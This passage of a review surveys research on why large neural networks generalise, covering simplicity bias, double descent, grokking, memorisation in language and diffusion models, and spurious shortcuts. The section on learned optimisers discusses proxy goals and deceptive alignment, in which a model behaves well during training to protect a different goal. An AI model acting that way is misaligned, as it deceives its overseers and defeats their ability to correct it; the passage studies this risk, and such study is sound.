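Step 3 has good experimental support in small networks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven binary digits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions. They gave an untrained ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, *K*, by writing its 128 answers in a row and estimating how far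 the row could be compressed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell exponentially as *K* rose.

The preference has to be strong, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. Raising *K* from 20 to 30 multiplies the number of functions by about 1,000. If each function with *K* = 30 is about 1,000 times less likely than each one with *K* = 20, a random network is as likely to compute some function with *K* = 30 as some function with *K* = 20. With a slightly weaker preference, complex functions dominate.

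Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that they were more likely overall.

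They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the strings until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse. A learner that picked at random among the 2<sup>64</sup> perfect fits did no better than chance. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

Gradient descent found functions of each complexity about as often as random sampling would. This suggests that the bias comes mostly from the network's design and starting weights. The experiments explain why a network with spare capacity generalises at all. But Mingard and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of why one such network does better than another, and they did not compare larger networks with smaller ones.

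### What a larger network adds

For the norm, step 4 is almost a mathematical fact. If one set of fits contains another, its smallest norm can't be larger. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and answer 5, a model with only the first input needs a parameter of 5, while a model with both inputs can use the parameters (1, 2), which have a smaller norm. The features in Belkin and colleagues' experiments are random, so no finite network is certain to contain the smallest-norm function overall, but larger networks approximate it better.

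Step 4 is much weaker for description length. A wider network can compute everything a narrower one can, by setting its extra weights to zero, but most of the additional functions it can compute are complex. The smaller network may already be able to express the short rule, as in Song and Ye's experiments, where some of the smallest networks that could learn division found it. Mingard and colleagues' network could already express every function of seven binary digits, so widening it would add no new functions. Any benefit would have to come from a stronger bias towards simple ones.

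Mingard and colleagues also tested the effect of more complex functions by varying the maximum complexity of the functions a learner could return. The error was lowest when the maximum equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further increased the random learner's error in proportion, but hardly affected the network with the strong bias. So a strong bias can make additional complex candidates harmless, although they didn't improve the result. Widening a network isn't quite the same, because it could add simple candidates too.

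Shah and Hubinger nearly agreed on what step 4 requires. Hubinger imagined a learner that picks, from a growing set of hypotheses, the one with the best combination of fit and prior probability. The fit improves until it is perfect. After that, the learner can improve only by finding hypotheses with a higher prior probability, which produces the second descent. Shah replied that this happens only if the best hypothesis was missing from the earlier, smaller sets, and Hubinger confirmed that this was his model. The argument therefore depends on small networks being unable to express the simple solution, which is plausible for smooth curves built from random features but not for a rule that a small network can learn.

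Shah added that a learner of this kind might never fit the noise, because its prior could rule out memorising. Another commenter asked whether double descent would still occur if many fits were averaged, instead of using the single fit that training returns. Cheng and Spiegel's later experiments suggest that it mostly would not, since averaging removed most of the peak. Part of a larger network's advantage near the threshold may therefore be that any single fit is less erratic.

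Size could also help by making a good solution easier to find. Hubinger's first post mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that a large network with random weights is likely to contain a small subnetwork already close to a good solution. If so, a smaller network could express the same function but would be less likely to learn it.

### Smoother fits in wider networks

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, measured smoothness directly. They trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, for 4,000 epochs and without weight decay or similar aids. For each network they calculated

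*J* = average over the training images of |∂*L*/∂*x*|,

where *L* is the loss on an image and *x* its pixel values. *J* is large if a slight change to the pixels changes the loss a lot. They measured it at the training images themselves and along paths of slightly altered copies.

*J* peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell steadily, along with the test error, as the networks grew. The curvature of the loss followed the same pattern. The results also held for ResNets with more usual training settings, and for CIFAR-100 without wrong labels. This is good evidence that larger networks fit their data more smoothly. However, a network that is very confident in its training labels has a nearly flat loss around the training examples, so *J* can fall because the network has become more confident, even if the function itself is no smoother.

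Gamba and colleagues found that wide networks gave the wrong label to the whole neighbourhood of a mislabelled image. This differs from the common picture from polynomial regression, in which a large model can pass through a wrong data point with a narrow spike and return to the true curve on either side. Smoothness therefore helps around correctly labelled images but does harm around mislabelled ones.

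Two further experiments separated smoothness from generalisation. The first changed 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Larger networks became smoother around both correct and wrong labels, but the test error showed double descent only for the untouched classes. The second gave every image in CIFAR-10 a random label. The loss again became smoother past the threshold, although every network did little better than guessing on new images. A larger network can therefore have a smoother, and in that sense simpler, solution even when there is no rule to find.

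### Description length and older theory

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. He points to guarantees that work for any countable set of functions. Before seeing the data, give each function *h* a prior probability *P*(*h*). In the basic version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*)),

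where *m* is the number of training examples. The size of the set doesn't appear in the formula. If the prior gives a function that takes *K* bits to describe a probability of 2<sup>−K</sup>, only the length of the description matters, however many other functions the network could have learned.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a true error at most 8 percentage points above its training error. For 10,000 bits, the figure is 26 points. Storing 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and the formula allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The formula is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' experiment because the guarantee depends on the function the network learned and not just on what it could learn.

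Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. The learner can use any function but favours some over others, so nobody has to restrict the set of functions in advance. His argument also makes double descent weaker evidence that deep networks are special, since linear models show it too. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* adds that kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between examples, can also fit noisy data perfectly and still do well on new data.

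The guarantees support the part of step 3 that links simplicity to good performance on new data. But they take the function as given, so they don't explain why training finds one with a short description or why a larger network would find one with a shorter description. Wilson himself says that deep learning remains mysterious in other ways.

DeMoss and colleagues came close to measuring Hubinger's "essential complexity". Compressing a network's weights directly is a poor way to measure it, because most of the file is noise left over from the random initial weights and training. They therefore searched for a cruder version of the network, with rounded and simplified weights, whose training loss was within a fixed amount of the original's, and applied ordinary file compression to that. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by compressing the original weights directly.

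They applied this to transformers trained on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. With regularisation, the compressed size rose while a network memorised and fell as it generalised. Without regularisation, the size stayed high and the networks never generalised. This supports part (b) of the claim with a measure based on description length, whereas earlier work relied on weight norms or wave patterns.

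The evidence has limits. In the main experiments, DeMoss and colleagues used their own penalty, which directly encourages compressible weights, along with noise and weight decay. When they simplified the weights only by rounding, the method did not detect the rise and fall in complexity in networks trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction. The compressed networks were also too large for Wilson's formula to give a useful guarantee about the error rate. With the roughly 2,550 sums used for addition, a network would have to compress to less than about a kilobyte. The experiments also didn't compare networks of different widths, so although they show that a network becomes simpler as it groks, they don't show that larger networks end up simpler.

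Finzi and colleagues did compare models of different sizes, using copies of the Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each size, they took the copy that had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They prove a guarantee for a rounded and slightly smoothed version of the model:

expected loss ≤ training loss + *C* ln *V* + Σ√*C* + √(2*C*) + rounding loss.

Here *V* is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the rounding loss is the increase in loss from storing each parameter in only *b* bits. *C* is approximately *b* ln 2 times the number of parameters per token. For *b* = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the four added terms are estimated at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. Together they add about 1.8 to a training loss of around 2, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for giving every token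 equal probability.

The guarantee becomes tighter as the models grow, because their loss varies less and they tolerate rounding better. Finzi and colleagues also find that the information in a model grows with its number of parameters, but more slowly. Suppose a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, holds five times as much information. It holds half as much information per token, which improves the guarantee, but it is more complex overall. These findings are compatible with a larger model learning more rules and memorising more text, and they don't test step 5, which is about models trained on the same data.

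Hubinger similarly restricted his own claim. When a commenter asked whether a human's idea of a dog must then be simpler than an image classifier's, he replied that double descent definitely supports the claim only for networks that fit the same dataset perfectly. He still thought larger models tend to be better at finding simple solutions, but he expected a brain's idea of a dog to be more complicated because it has learned from far more data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, makes a weaker claim. It states only that training *may* select a smoother or smaller-norm fit far past the threshold, and that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

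### Learned optimisers and proxy goals

Hubinger's interest in this comes from AI safety. He is concerned about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for actions or plans that achieve some goal. He regards them as simple, compressed policies. For example, a network that has to find its way through thousands of mazes could store a route for each or learn one search procedure that works in all of them, and the search procedure takes less to specify.

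The goal of that search may differ from the one the developers intended. If every exit in the training mazes has a green door, a model that looks for green doors does as well in training as one that looks for exits. Hubinger argues that a bias towards simplicity and speed would favour such a proxy goal when it is simpler or faster to compute. He suggests that the same bias could favour deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. If step 5 is right, these pressures persist as models grow.

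Maxwell replied that the argument for mesa-optimisers is about description length, while gradient descent may prefer smoothness. Even if gradient descent does favour compressible functions, it may favour ones that are not optimisers. A later comment on *Inductive biases stick around* adds that search procedures are short to write down because they repeat the same step, but an ordinary network needs separate weights for each repetition. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so successive steps still need separate layers. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, since they reuse all their weights for each new token. Shah thought the case for mesa-optimisation should not depend on double descent, because humans are optimisers even though, in his view, they have too few parameters to fit their data.

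*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a later post, bases a similar worry on grokking. It proposes that a model could first memorise a complicated policy and then replace parts of it with an optimiser. This would make the model simpler whenever

complexity of the memorised part > complexity of the optimiser + complexity of specifying when to use it.

If the memorised part takes 10,000 bits, the optimiser 2,000 and the conditions 500, the switch saves 7,500 bits. The optimiser could then handle more of the policy as it improves. According to the post, larger models and more data also make grokking stronger and faster. Song and Ye's results fit this only in part, because their larger networks learned the rule sooner but consistent grokking disappeared with the largest tables.

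The commenter LawrenceC objected that grokking and double descent occur in set-ups that differ materially from language-model training, so they don't supply a mechanism for it. In grokking experiments, a network is trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples until its training loss is close to zero. In the language-model training that Finzi and colleagues analyse, the model processes each text about once and never fits it perfectly, so it has no complete set of memorised answers for a rule to replace. LawrenceC still thought that both phenomena hint at a general pattern in which simple solutions often exist but don't work until many parts of a network align. If so, the experiments are suggestive about language models, but they don't establish that optimisers or proxy goals emerge in the same way.

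### Gwern's proposal

The essayist Gwern makes a bold recent version of the claim in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He accepts that today's language models memorise more as they get bigger, but he thinks this is because they are still far too small for their data, and training leads them to the nearest solution that works, a mixture of memorised facts and statistical tricks. Human brains, he argues, have vastly more connections than their limited experience requires, which is why they memorise badly but generalise well.

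He proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of carefully filtered and varied text. With 100 trillion parameters, that is a million per word, roughly 20 million times the ratio that Finzi and colleagues assume. The learning rate would swing repeatedly between very high and very low values. High rates would "catapult" the network out of solutions based on memorising, and low rates would consolidate what it finds. The huge number of parameters is supposed to provide smooth paths between solutions.

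If he is right, such a model would do badly for most of its training and memorise little of its training text, then start to generalise across many tasks at once. It would also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Gwern cites a theoretical result suggesting that image models need to be at least a hundred times larger to resist them. Gamba and colleagues consider their findings on smoothness consistent with the same theory, but those findings also show that a smooth fit can spread a wrong label.

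Gwern also cites Huang and colleagues' regimes, in which a larger network can move from partial generalisation to grokking. But their networks grokked only when they had enough data. When the training set became too small, Varma and colleagues' networks lost a rule they had already learned. Gwern would address this by filtering out as much text that rewards memorising as possible. It is not known whether filtering can compensate for so little data, and the results on small arithmetic tasks give some reason for doubt.

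His conclusion about safety is nearly the opposite of Hubinger's. He suggests that a model that truly generalises could learn the values underlying a large body of moral text instead of imitating acceptable answers, and that researchers could interpret it more easily. But generalisation alone would not ensure safety, because a model could understand those values and still pursue something else, which is the possibility that worries Hubinger.

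Gwern calls the proposal speculative and says that there is essentially no research on language models of this size. He suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would hold out the hardest 0.1% of problems and look for training methods that make accuracy on them improve faster with scale, even if the average score is worse. They would then examine the network to see whether it had replaced its heuristics with a real algorithm. A failure would be hard to interpret, because Gwern expects promising runs to look like failures until they have trained for long enough.

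## Model size and memorisation in language and image models

If Gwern is right that language models memorise more as they get bigger, that is a serious problem for part (d) of the claim, that general rules increasingly replace memorisation. But much depends on whether the training text grows with the model. Training a larger model on the same text gives it more parameters for each token, while enlarging both may leave that ratio unchanged. Most experiments on memorisation keep the text fixed, although developers usually enlarge it along with the model.

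### Larger models on the same text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the best-known early measurements in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of public models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825 GB collection of text. To test extraction, they took passages of different lengths from the Pile, gave a model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each, and had it supply the rest.

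The extractable share rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of the passages, so this trend implies about 21% for the smallest model and about 53% for the largest. The sample deliberately favours passages that occur many times in the Pile, so these percentages don't apply to the whole dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

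A larger model might complete more passages because it predicts text better. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of similarly sized models trained on different web text. The GPT-2 model closest in size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did not complete a larger share. Most of the increase in GPT-Neo's completions with size therefore comes from memorised text.

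Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, tracked memorisation during training in language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token of training text as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the text before it. On a collection of about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes through the text to predict 90% of the tokens correctly, even when every size used the same learning rate. They also generally memorised more of the training text before they began to overfit, as shown by a rise in the loss on held-out text.

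Larger models seemed to forget less, too. Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of held-out text, then returned to the normal training data and tracked the model's accuracy on that batch. Accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. But this measure includes tokens that the model would have predicted correctly without seeing the batch. Larger models are likely to predict more such tokens, so better generalisation may partly explain both this difference and their apparently faster memorising.

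In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified the sequences that the Pythia models reproduce word for word. These models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced exactly the next 32.

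| Category | How the researchers identified it | Typical content | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six duplicates in the Pile | Software licences, web page code, religious texts | Remained the majority of memorised sequences |
| Reconstruction | A short repeating pattern or a sequence that counts upwards | Chapter indexes, numbered lists in code | Barely grew |
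| Recollection | Everything else | Rarer legal and religious passages, less regular code | Rose from 4.49% to 11.34% of memorised sequences |

Reconstruction is the category closest to a general rule, since a model can continue such a sequence without having seen it before. The smallest models could already do this almost as well as the largest. The larger models mostly added stored text, and the share of rare sequences grew fastest. This is the opposite of what part (d) predicts.

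The categories are rough, however. Prashanth and colleagues recognised only two kinds of pattern, and much of the recollected code follows more complicated ones. They also suspect that the recollected legal and religious passages are slight variants of common texts. A model could reproduce such a variant by recalling the common text and applying a small stored difference, so some recollection may involve more than storage.

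### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much data a language model can memorise by training GPT-style transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, with 2,048 possible tokens at each position. Each token takes 11 bits to record, so each sequence takes 704 bits, and because the tokens are random, no rule can shorten it. As they added sequences, the total number of bits that a model had memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with a million parameters can therefore store about 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 complete sequences.

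The figure ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2 bits across model designs, and Song and Ye found only 0.785 bits in their small transformers. Each measurement is a lower limit on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the additional bits held no training data.

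At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 TB, roughly 1,900 times the estimated capacity. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model can't have stored most of its training text. This estimate assumes that 3.6 bits per parameter still holds for a model 400 times as large as the largest one in the capacity measurements.

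Even so, 3.6 GB is enough for about 7,000 uncompressed novels at half a megabyte each, though a real model also needs its parameters for everything else it does. A model can therefore retain almost nothing of an average page and still reproduce particular documents exactly.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether the training text grows along with the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated capacity | Capacity per training token |
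|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 GB | 0.0019 bits |
| 80 billion | 15 trillion | 36 GB | 0.019 bits |
| 80 billion | 150 trillion | 36 GB | 0.0019 bits |

A model ten times as large can store ten times as much text. If the training text stays the same, the share it can store also grows tenfold. If the text grows tenfold too, the share stays the same, and if the text grows faster than the model, the share falls. In that last case, someone who measures the share could conclude that larger models memorise less, while someone who counts the stored documents could conclude that they memorise more.

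### When the text exceeds the capacity

A model can learn random sequences only by memorising them, so Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text after removing all duplicate sequences. As they increased the size of the training set, unintended memorisation rose until it approached the model's capacity. With still more text it fell, and the models did better on new text.

Their explanation is that a model which can't store every text separately has to save space by using what the texts have in common. In this case, more data, rather than a larger model, causes a general solution to take over from memorisation. Enlarging the model while keeping the text fixed has the opposite effect, because a larger model can store more before it runs out of room. In these experiments, memorisation of each text rose with the number of parameters and fell with the size of the training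 set.

The test loss showed double descent along the same axis. It rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the training set exceeded it. This resembles the peak that Nakkiran and colleagues found, but with capacity and data both measured in bits. The researchers also report double descent for random sequences. A model can't learn anything general from those, so sharing information between texts can't be the whole explanation. A model with too much data to memorise may also become less confident in wrong predictions, as happened in Cheng and Spiegel's experiment with random labels.

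Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. They compare separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, and the change occurs where the data exceed a model's capacity. Unlike the grokking that Power and colleagues observed in networks with a fixed training set, this result involves no delay between fitting the training data and generalising, so it is not evidence that language models grok in the original sense.

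The extraction results of Morris and colleagues seem to conflict with those Carlini and colleagues got from GPT-Neo. When trained on the largest datasets, the Morris models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so all the successful extractions could come from good prediction. The main difference is that Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their data, while Carlini and colleagues deliberately sampled passages with many copies. Together, the results suggest that models usually retain little of a text that appears once in a very large training set, but often memorise the whole of a text that appears hundreds of times.

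Morris and colleagues also tested how well the ratio of capacity to data predicts memorisation in larger models. They used a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text had been in its training set, and scored the guesses on a scale where 0.5 means chance. They used a formula based on their smaller models to calculate how much data should produce scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and one with about 125 million scored 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98, so the prediction was least accurate in the middle of the range. The formula implies that this method should fail for an average text in today's language models, because they train on so much data.

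### Repeated documents and the learning rate

Averages are a poor guide to how much a model memorises documents that it sees several times. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, tested the effect of repetition on existing Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They continued training each model on three groups of 200 long Wikipedia articles, shown once, four times and six times respectively, and left out a fourth group of 200 for comparison. Afterwards they gave the model the beginning of each article's training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens.

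After six passes through the text, the models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters reproduced under 1% of the endings on average. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reproduced 47%, and Llama 3.1 of the same size reproduced 67%. After a single pass, the 70-billion-parameter models reproduced roughly 5%. The largest model could already reproduce more than 10% of the endings in the comparison group, presumably because its original training data included Wikipedia.

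Singh and colleagues describe these articles as memorised, but a correct ending after a long prompt doesn't prove that a model could recite the whole article. The 405-billion-parameter model learned the repeated articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter ones. The researchers attribute this to using the same training settings for every model, and they ran the largest model only once.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied memorisation during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. They split each dataset in half, fine-tuned one model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same private detail, such as a phone number. Both models can learn what phone numbers look like, but only one has seen that particular number, so a higher probability from that model indicates memorisation.

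Higher learning rates led to more memorisation, even when the researchers compared models at the same training loss, so differences in learning rate can hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one. On student essays, the largest Pythia model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, and the least when its rate was lowered. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training each model at its lowest loss on held-out data. When they trained for longer, larger models memorised more. On a set of medical cases, larger models memorised more at both stopping points.

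Any comparison of memorisation across model sizes needs to include the learning rate and when training stopped. In the Llama experiment, a learning rate suited to small models may have exaggerated memorisation in the 70-billion-parameter models. The jump from under 1% to 47% is probably too large for the learning rate alone to explain, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of model size.

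In the same work, the researchers also tested whether models memorise fewer answers when they can learn a rule. They invented job applications in which a "portal number" followed from six visible details by an unstated rule, and they varied how hard the rule was. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorised almost none of the numbers. When it was too hard, they linked each number to the applicant's name and identification code instead. A model that can work out an answer is therefore less likely to memorise it. Larger models might memorise less if they could work out more answers, but models of different sizes memorised similar amounts on this task.

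Rare examples were the hardest to protect from memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples with unpredictable answers into a training set of 2,000. The models memorised these answers more strongly than models trained on the 20 examples alone. The other examples contained patterns that took several passes to learn, so training continued for longer, and each extra pass gave the models another chance to memorise the unpredictable answers.

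### Size and rare tasks

If a larger model keeps more of its training data, this might also help it to learn rules. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, make this argument, starting from a common formula for the loss of a language model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

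*L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* are constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> remains. For α = 0.46, making the model ten times as large reduces this term to about 35% of its value. With enough data, the larger model can therefore reach a loss that the smaller one could not, however long it trained. The researchers warn that the formula may not hold for unlimited data, so they use it only as motivation.

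To find out what the smaller model fails to learn, they analysed a simple network that has to share a limited number of internal features between several regression tasks. The benefit of a feature is

frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task,

and the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the greatest benefit. Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The first five features of the common task are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the best feature of the rare task is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features spends them all on the common task. With room for five, it also begins to learn the rare one.

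Besides having room for a rare task, a network must remember what it learned from one example until it sees another. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples at once to keep the total the same. Narrow networks learned a little each time, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the rare task returned. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. A wide network fits the common tasks so well that they no longer cause large updates, which leaves the features for the rare task undisturbed.

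They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, to which they had added two artificial tasks: comparing two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of which they held out. They varied how often examples of the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did well on the held-out examples, so they had not merely memorised the ones they saw.

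The updates inside the models were also consistent with the explanation. The researchers compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain neurons with the direction that would help the comparison task, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 20-million-parameter model, the score averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches, so ordinary text often disturbed the neurons needed for the task. In the billion-parameter model, the score stayed close to zero.

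These results support the idea that larger models learn more general rules, but not that the rules replace memorisation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a larger model finds more rules partly because it retains individual examples for longer, though they present this as one of several explanations that may all be true. It goes further than Feldman's argument, in which memorising a rare example helps mainly with others like it. The evidence from language models covers only two artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues also point out that supplying more examples of a rare task might take fewer resources than enlarging the model.

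### Grokking during pretraining

In the OLMo experiment, the larger models grokked modular addition during pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They generalised late, and only when the task appeared often. The researchers found wave patterns inside these models like those Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks. Grokking can therefore occur while a model is also learning ordinary language.

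But the addition examples repeat far more often than most pretraining text. With 1,000 examples per batch for about 50,000 steps, each of the 5,000 training examples appears roughly 10,000 times, much as in the original grokking experiments. So this result doesn't show that models grok what they learn from ordinary text.

One hint of a late change in ordinary pretraining comes from the largest Pythia model, in which the proportion of reconstructed sequences rose suddenly after about 86% of training. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to continue more complex patterns, but did not test this. Even if they are right, nothing indicates that a rule replaced stored answers, since the total number of memorised sequences kept rising. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found no sign that the method Pythia used once it was good at arithmetic had replaced an older one.

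### Image generators

Memorising and generalising conflict more sharply in diffusion models, which generate images, than in classifiers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it produces a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. A classifier can fit every training label and still classify new photographs, but a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce its training pictures. To produce new pictures, it therefore has to learn something general before it memorises, which reverses the usual order in grokking.

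Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested how size affects this order. They trained models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and separately varied the number of training images from 2,048 to 16,384. They counted memorisation as starting when the loss on test images began to diverge from the training loss. To measure quality, they compared the distribution of generated images with that of real ones, and took the best value before memorisation began.

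| Change | Start of memorisation | Best image quality before memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same images | Sooner | Better |
| More images, same model | Later, in proportion to their number | Better |

Enlarging the model and enlarging the dataset both improved quality, even though they change the ratio of capacity to data in opposite directions, so that ratio alone does not determine quality. At its best point in training, a larger model produces better new images than a smaller one, but it also starts copying sooner, so which of them generalises better depends on when training stops. With eight times as many images, a model can train for about eight times as long before it starts to copy. Marion and Wu argue that commercial systems use such huge datasets that training ends long before that point. Their own models and datasets were small, however, and they acknowledge that some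 of their findings may not carry over to larger ones.

They also found an unexpected form of double descent. During training, the distance between generated and real images first fell, then rose, then fell again. This happened with both training and test images, so a growing gap between the training and test distances can't explain the rise. They suspected that the model learned coarse and fine details at different speeds, but found no pattern to support this when they separated the loss by noise level. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

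The distances remained nearly equal for training and test images even after the model had begun to copy. Both sets come from the same source, so a collection of copied training images resembles the test images about as closely as good new images do. A better score on this kind of measure therefore can't show whether a larger image model has learned more general structure or made better copies.

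## Model size and misleading shortcuts

A network that has not memorised its training data may still have learned a misleading shortcut instead of the rule its developers wanted, and ordinary test error doesn't reveal this. The preference for simple solutions that part (c) of the claim relies on could make the problem worse, because a misleading cue may be simpler than the rule.

### When a simple cue competes with better ones

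*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes datasets that let a network choose between simple and complex features. (This is Harshay Shah, not the Rohin Shah who debated with Hubinger.) Each synthetic example has 50 inputs, any one of which is enough to classify every example. One input is simple because it is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a classifier needs only one cut-off. The other 49 each have a range split into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four cut-offs.

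After training the networks, the researchers shuffled the values of some inputs among the examples, which breaks the link between those inputs and the labels. They then scored the networks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple input lowered the score to 0.5. Shuffling all the complex inputs left it at 1.0, so the networks had ignored them. The result was the same with 249 complex inputs. When the researchers removed the simple input, the networks learned the complex ones and classified everything correctly, which shows that they had enough data and capacity to do this.

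The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on photographs, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could get 95.4% right from the photographs alone.

In the next experiment, the simple input was unreliable. It carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a network that used nothing else could get at most about 95% right. The complex inputs, now with seven bands each, were still perfect predictors. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple input was shuffled. Tripling the width or adding a second layer made almost no difference. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the examples with an uninformative simple input, even though they could have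 classified them all correctly using the complex inputs.

A "simple" feature here is one that needs few cut-offs, not necessarily one with a short description. A small norm does not obviously explain the result either. Shah and colleagues argue that a network with the widest margin between the classes would use all the features, but they prove that a one-hidden-layer network trained by gradient descent can rely almost entirely on the simple one. They only conjecture that misleading cues in real data are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that this line of evidence relies on partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general definition.

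### Average error and worst-group error

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how model size affects the use of such cues in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Their Waterbirds dataset shows cut-out birds pasted onto landscapes, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell whether someone is blond, and few of the blond people are men. Each combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, forms a group, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group.

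With ordinary training, larger models had a lower average error, which fell to 4.2% on Waterbirds and 4.6% on CelebA. But the worst-group error stayed near 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA at every model size. The researchers then divided the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data, so that every group counted equally. This helped small models much more than large ones.

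| Dataset | Model, trained with rare groups weighted up | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet10 of width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide ResNet10s that fit the training data | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Larger models that fit the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

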